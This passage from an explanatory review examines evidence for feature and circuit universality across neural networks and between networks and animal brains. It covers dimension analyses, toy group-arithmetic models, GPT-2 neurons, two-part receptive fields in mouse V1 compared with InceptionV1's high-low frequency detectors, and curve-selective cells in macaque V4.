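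More universal dimensions were easier to interpret. Volunteers looked at the 64 photographs with the largest weights on a dimension and said whether the photographs shared an object or idea, a visual appearance, both or neither. They found no recognisable theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. The pattern also held at three earlier depths in the networks. The result fits the finding that shared neurons are more coherent, but it comes from a different method that used human judges.

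Differences in architecture, training task, data and size did not explain which dimensions recurred. This favours broad universality, but only in how models group objects. Two models could both group dogs together, one by fur and the other by body shape, and score highly on the same dimension. The method cannot distinguish a fur detector from a dog detector, and it provides no evidence about circuits.

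The survey also found that removing a model-specific dimension damaged the account of that model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one. The correlation between a dimension's universality and its importance was 0.01. Thasarathan and colleagues, however, found a correlation of 0.63 between how often a feature fired in all three models and how much it contributed to the reconstruction. The results may differ because their autoencoder had to represent three models at once, which favours shared features, while Mahner and colleagues analysed each model separately before comparing them. Analysing models separately is fairer to features that only one model has, and the survey's result suggests that a catalogue of universal features would leave out a good deal of any particular network.

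### Outside vision

Almost all these studies compare features, but *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) compares the algorithms that very small networks learn. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group, a set of operations, such as rotations, in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the same set. Adding hours on a clock is a simple example. From the trained weights, they found that the networks used the same general method, which was to turn each element into a small matrix and multiply the matrices.

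However, a group has several suitable sets of matrices, and networks trained from different random starts learned different sets, in different orders. In clock arithmetic, this is like one network tracking the hour with a hand that goes round once in twelve hours and another using a faster hand. The evidence for circuit universality was therefore mixed, because the networks learned circuits from the same family but not the same particular circuit. Results from this task alone can't establish whether networks trained on photographs have more or less freedom in which circuits they learn.

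Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared neurons in GPT-2 language models that differed in their random starting weights. They found that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently fired on the same inputs across the models, and that those neurons tended to be interpretable. Like the 2015 study of AlexNet, this tests feature universality under easy conditions. The low figure suggests that most neurons don't have counterparts in other models, though features spread over several neurons could still recur.

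### Curve detectors in a second network

Nobody seems to have repeated the seven arguments on curve detectors in another network. Researchers have applied a few of the methods, each to different models:

| Method | Use on curve features outside InceptionV1 |
|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Olah and colleagues for AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50; Thasarathan and colleagues for the last layers of three transformers |
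| Dataset examples | Hand labelling of features in a vision transformer |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves at every angle in the same transformer |
| Joint tuning with rotated photographs | No published test |
| Feature implementation | No published test for curves; one step for high-low frequency detectors in three networks |
| Feature use | No published test |
| Handwritten circuits | No published test |

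The lower half of the table lists the evidence that would bear on circuit universality. Olah and colleagues reported at least some equivariance in every model trained on natural images they had studied, which hints that weights rotate with features in other models too, but their detailed examples of such circuits came from InceptionV1. Later researchers who tested curves more thoroughly, such as Gorton, also mostly used InceptionV1.

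ResNetV2-50 would be a good network for repeating the full study, because the Circuits thread has already visualized its curve detectors and its weights are public. Researchers could write down beforehand what the InceptionV1 account predicts about the weights into and out of each detector. They could then choose candidate neurons by their responses to drawn curves instead of by their feature visualizations, and report every layer in which they found none. A transformer would be harder to study, since attention also moves information between patches and there is no single grid of weights to inspect. The original study of ten neurons took months, which may be why nobody has repeated it.

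## Universality between artificial networks and brains

All the networks compared so far are artificial, and researchers trained most of them on photographs. Brains learn differently, from other images and without labels. In 2020 Olah and colleagues speculated that brains might still learn similar features. They wrote that it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality if researchers used artificial networks to predict an unknown feature and then found it in an animal. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other, might be such a feature.

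Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, described mouse cells that resemble this candidate.

### Finding what excites a mouse's neuron

The team recorded from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, using a method called an inception loop, which does not involve InceptionV1. On the first day, an awake mouse with its head held still looked at 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs, each for half a second. The team used a microscope to record thousands of neurons, which contained a protein that glows when a cell is active.

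Overnight, the researchers trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image. All the neurons shared three convolutional layers, and each had its own output weights. The model also corrected for eye movements, running and pupil size. Its training target was the recorded activity, not the names of objects. To score it on 100 photographs that it had not trained on, the team used

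normalised correlation = (correlation of prediction with response) / (highest correlation the neuron's noise allows)

For example, a hypothetical neuron with a correlation of 0.5, where noise limits the maximum to 0.7, would score 0.71. The median score across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice was also 0.71, so the model predicted the cells well but far from perfectly.

The next step was close to feature visualization. Starting from noise, the researchers optimised the image that most excited each neuron in the model, and blurred the gradient to suppress fine artifacts. They then made 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible but still excited it, by minimising

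L = (1/20) Σᵢ max(0.85 − rᵢ / r*, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

Here rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, r* is the response to the most exciting image, and d is the distance between two images in pixel values. The first term penalises any image whose predicted response falls below 85% of r*. The second, weighted by λ, pushes the two most similar images apart. The team also fixed the contrast of every image at a level typical of the photographs, which makes extreme superstimuli less likely.

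On the second day, the same mice viewed the optimised images while the microscope recorded the same neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced about 75% of the response to the most exciting image, compared with a predicted 85%. The control images were closer to the most exciting image, pixel by pixel, than any of the varied ones. Random alterations of the most exciting image produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, and similar patches of photographs produced 63%. The optimised images therefore captured something specific about each cell.

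### A receptive field in two parts

For many neurons, one part of the image stayed the same in all 20 versions, while the rest looked like different cut-outs from a single sheet of texture. Ding and colleagues called this bipartite invariance. To test it, they built new images from the formula

image = m_V · T + m_F · M

where T is a cut-out from a texture optimised for the neuron, M is the neuron's most exciting image, and the masks m_V and m_F select the variable and the fixed part of the receptive field. In living mice, these images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images. Images made entirely of shifted texture produced only 31%, so the fixed part could not tolerate the same shifts.

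The variable part contributed more to the response than the fixed part. When the researchers blanked out the fixed part of the most exciting image, the neurons still gave 74% of their response. When they blanked out the variable part, 33% remained.

In about three quarters of the neurons, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part, and only about 5% showed the opposite preference. This made the team suspect that the cells help find the edges of objects. They took photographs of birds whose outlines people had already marked, and searched more than a million crops for those that most excited each neuron. The boundary between bird and background matched the division of the receptive field better in these crops than in random ones for 51% of neurons, and worse for 5%.

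They then replaced the birds and backgrounds with striped patterns. Some images had one pattern throughout, and in others the stripes differed across the bird's outline in frequency, angle or both. Of the neurons, 99.1% preferred an image with a boundary, while most simulated cells of the classical types preferred a single pattern. The preference for a difference in frequency was more modest. Among neurons that preferred a boundary, 78% preferred one with a difference in frequency and 60% one with a difference in angle. Each share would be two thirds if the three kinds of boundary were equally preferred.

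The researchers ran all these boundary tests in the model, not in living mice. This matters for the comparison with InceptionV1 because a high-low frequency detector is defined by its response to a change of frequency.

### A prediction or a later resemblance

The public record suggests that the mouse project did not set out to test the Distill work. The conference abstract *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, 2022) described cells that tolerated shifts in one part of the receptive field, but did not mention spatial frequency. The abstract of *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2023) added boundaries defined by frequency, but did not mention artificial detectors.

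A revised preprint by Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025), *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, suggested in its abstract that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. The abstract of the published paper leaves this out. In the discussion, Ding and colleagues write that their finding "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors, cite the Distill article, and suggest that brains and artificial networks may share the feature. They report no experiment of their own on a network trained to recognise objects.

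Olah and colleagues thanked Sophia Sanborn in 2020 for discussing links with neuroscience. She co-authored the 2025 and 2026 versions but not the 2023 one. The comparison may have reached the mouse team through her, though this is a guess.

The prediction came before the discovery in mice. Besides the remark in "Zoom In", *High-Low Frequency Detectors* suggested in January 2021 that frequency detection might be common in natural vision. But neither article named an animal or a brain area, or said how similar a cell would have to be to count as a match. The mouse team noticed the resemblance after it had found the cells.

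The team was not looking for high-low frequency detectors when it first described the cells, so a wish to confirm the prediction is unlikely to have shaped the recordings. The Distill researchers had also proposed one feature in advance, and a match to it is more impressive than one found by searching the 1,056 neurons of early vision afterwards for anything that looks like a mouse cell. However, nobody set a standard for a match beforehand, and a loose standard makes a match easier to find.

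### How closely the cells match

InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors and the mouse neurons both prefer fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Both also seem to respond more to the change in frequency than to the edge of an object. In the striped bird images, the variable part of the mouse receptive field lined up with the finer pattern whether that pattern filled the bird or the background. InceptionV1's detectors also respond to changes in texture where there is no object boundary.

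The details match less well:

| Property | High-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 | Two-part cells in mouse V1 |
|---|---|---|
| How common | 15 of the 256 neurons in mixed3a, or 6% | About three quarters of 1,200 sampled neurons have the frequency bias |
| Fine side | Fine texture in general, judging by the weights | Shifted cut-outs of one preferred texture |
| Coarse side | Coarse texture in general, judging by the weights | One fixed pattern |
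| Preferred angles | The family covers all 360 degrees | Not reported |
| Inputs | Separate detectors for fine and coarse texture | Unknown |
| Colour | Fine side looks green and magenta in optimised images | Unknown, as the images were greyscale |

The most striking difference is how common they are. The specialised detector makes up 6% of one layer, whereas most V1 cells share the tendency, so the two are an odd match. Some of the gap may come from the measurements, since Ding and colleagues counted any reliable difference in frequency between the two parts, while the Distill article picked out neurons with an obvious contrast. Researchers could settle this by running the mouse procedure on all 256 neurons of mixed3a and counting how many have a finer variable part.

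The coarse sides also seem to differ. When Ding and colleagues filled the fixed part with patches from random photographs, the response fell to 55%. If InceptionV1's detectors draw on a general detector for coarse texture, they should tolerate a switch between coarse patterns much better. The Distill work did not include this test, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

A test of circuit universality has to compare cells' inputs. Ding and colleagues had some evidence about wiring from MICrONS, a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse's visual cortex with a map of the connections between its cells. Using 19 neurons and their 706 connected pairs, they found that receiving cells tolerated more variation in the image than the cells that sent them signals. They did not examine whether a two-part cell receives one set of inputs tuned to fine texture and another tuned to coarse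 texture, as InceptionV1's detectors do, so the mouse results are evidence about shared features but not yet about shared circuits. They expect more complete maps to allow finer tests of how several inputs jointly shape a two-part cell.

### Shared methods and shared scenes

Both groups relied on images optimised through a convolutional network, so the method itself might have produced the resemblance. A good check on this comes from Ding and colleagues, who simulated 60 simple cells, which respond to stripes at one angle and position, and 60 complex cells, which respond to stripes at one angle but tolerate shifts. They added noise to the responses, trained the same kind of network on them and ran the same optimisation. This produced the striped patches that textbook descriptions predict, with only marginal differences in frequency between the two parts, so the procedure evidently does not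 impose a strong frequency bias on cells that lack one. A different network architecture also gave similar images for the same mouse neurons.

The recordings from living mice are stronger evidence, because a real neuron's response can contradict the model's prediction. They confirm that the two-part images excite the cells, but not that frequency is the reason. When the researchers put random photograph patches into the fixed part, the median correlation between a patch's typical frequency and the model's predicted response was −0.14. For the variable part it was 0.09. Squared, these figures mean that frequency accounted for about 2% and 1% of the variation in a typical neuron's predicted response. A weak correlation is unsurprising because random patches differ in many other ways, but a frequency detector should show a stronger one with cleaner stimuli. The obvious experiment is to show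 mice the drawings used in the Distill work, with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, rotated through every angle.

Another possible explanation is that the world contains many boundaries of this kind. A textured object often stands in front of something smoother or out of focus, so detecting the change would help a visual system separate objects from backgrounds. This explanation is compatible with universality and is probably the best reason to expect it. However, the mice had lived in a laboratory, which had little in common with the scenes in ImageNet. If shared image statistics are responsible, they must be very general, or evolution must have built the preference in.

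But the same explanation makes the discovery less surprising, and therefore weaker evidence for universality. Klymenko and Weisstein had reported in 1986 that differences in spatial frequency can determine which region people see as the object, often the finer one. Other experiments had shown that mice can use texture to separate an object from its background. In the University of Göttingen's announcement of the paper, Andreas Tolias, one of its authors, described differences in texture or spatial frequency as precisely the kinds of signals an animal needs for this. A neuroscientist who had never heard of InceptionV1 could have guessed that some cells detect them. If, to use an invented figure, there was a 30% chance of finding such cells even if universality were false, the likelihood ratio could be at most 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, which is useful support but not "extremely strong evidence".

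It is also unclear how many species should share a feature for it to count as universal. In *Jan's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Jan points out that some animals have pinwheels in V1, where cells with different preferred angles surround a point, and others do not. Jan concludes that universality in biology need not mean that every system has an exact copy of each feature. That is reasonable, but it makes universality harder to refute, since its proponents could excuse almost any missing feature. Ding and colleagues say their results still need to be compared with other species, such as monkeys.

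### Curves in the monkey brain

Curve detectors have a longer record in biology, so finding them in InceptionV1 could not predict something unknown about the brain. Olah and colleagues cited 2001 work by Pasupathy and Connor on cells in macaque area V4 that respond to the shape of an object's boundary. The Circuits group also modelled its drawn-curve experiments on such studies, so some of the similarity between the published tuning plots comes from using the same test.

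Later recordings strengthened the biological side of the comparison. Tang, Song and colleagues (2020) used two kinds of optical imaging in *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4* and found patches less than a millimetre across whose cells preferred curved contours to straight-edged ones. Within these patches, cells that preferred circles and cells that preferred curves at particular angles formed smaller clusters. Jiang and colleagues found patches about 300 micrometres wide made up almost entirely of curve-selective cells, and other patches selective for corners.

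The clusters are good evidence that curves are a real category in the monkey's visual system, since cells with similar preferences sit together. They don't show that a V4 cell is the same kind of detector as 3b:379. Tang and colleagues found that individual cells varied widely in the contours they preferred, even within one patch, whereas the ten neurons in mixed3b look like rotated copies of one another. Pospisil and colleagues also found a unit in AlexNet that responded like a V4 cell until they shifted the shapes, which is another reason not to infer a match from similar responses to one set of drawings.

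Combing, the slight preference of artificial curve detectors for short lines at right angles to the curve, could provide a more specific link. The Circuits group noted that another team had used a method similar to feature visualization on a neuron in a macaque's V4. One of the images that excited it most was a circular shape with lines protruding outwards. The group rightly called this weak evidence, because it comes from one neuron and people interpreted the image by eye. The match is also incomplete, because InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to lines on both sides of the curve, not just the outside.

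If combing turned out to be common in V4, its meaning would depend on which of the Circuits group's explanations is right. Wheels and clock faces seem less likely to have influenced a monkey's brain than a network trained on photographs. If combing is instead a by-product of how the detectors are built, finding it in monkeys would hint that the brain and the network share part of a circuit as well as a feature. Researchers could look for it by recording from the curve patches while a monkey views plain arcs, arcs with short perpendicular lines on one side or both, and arcs with the same lines running parallel to the curve.
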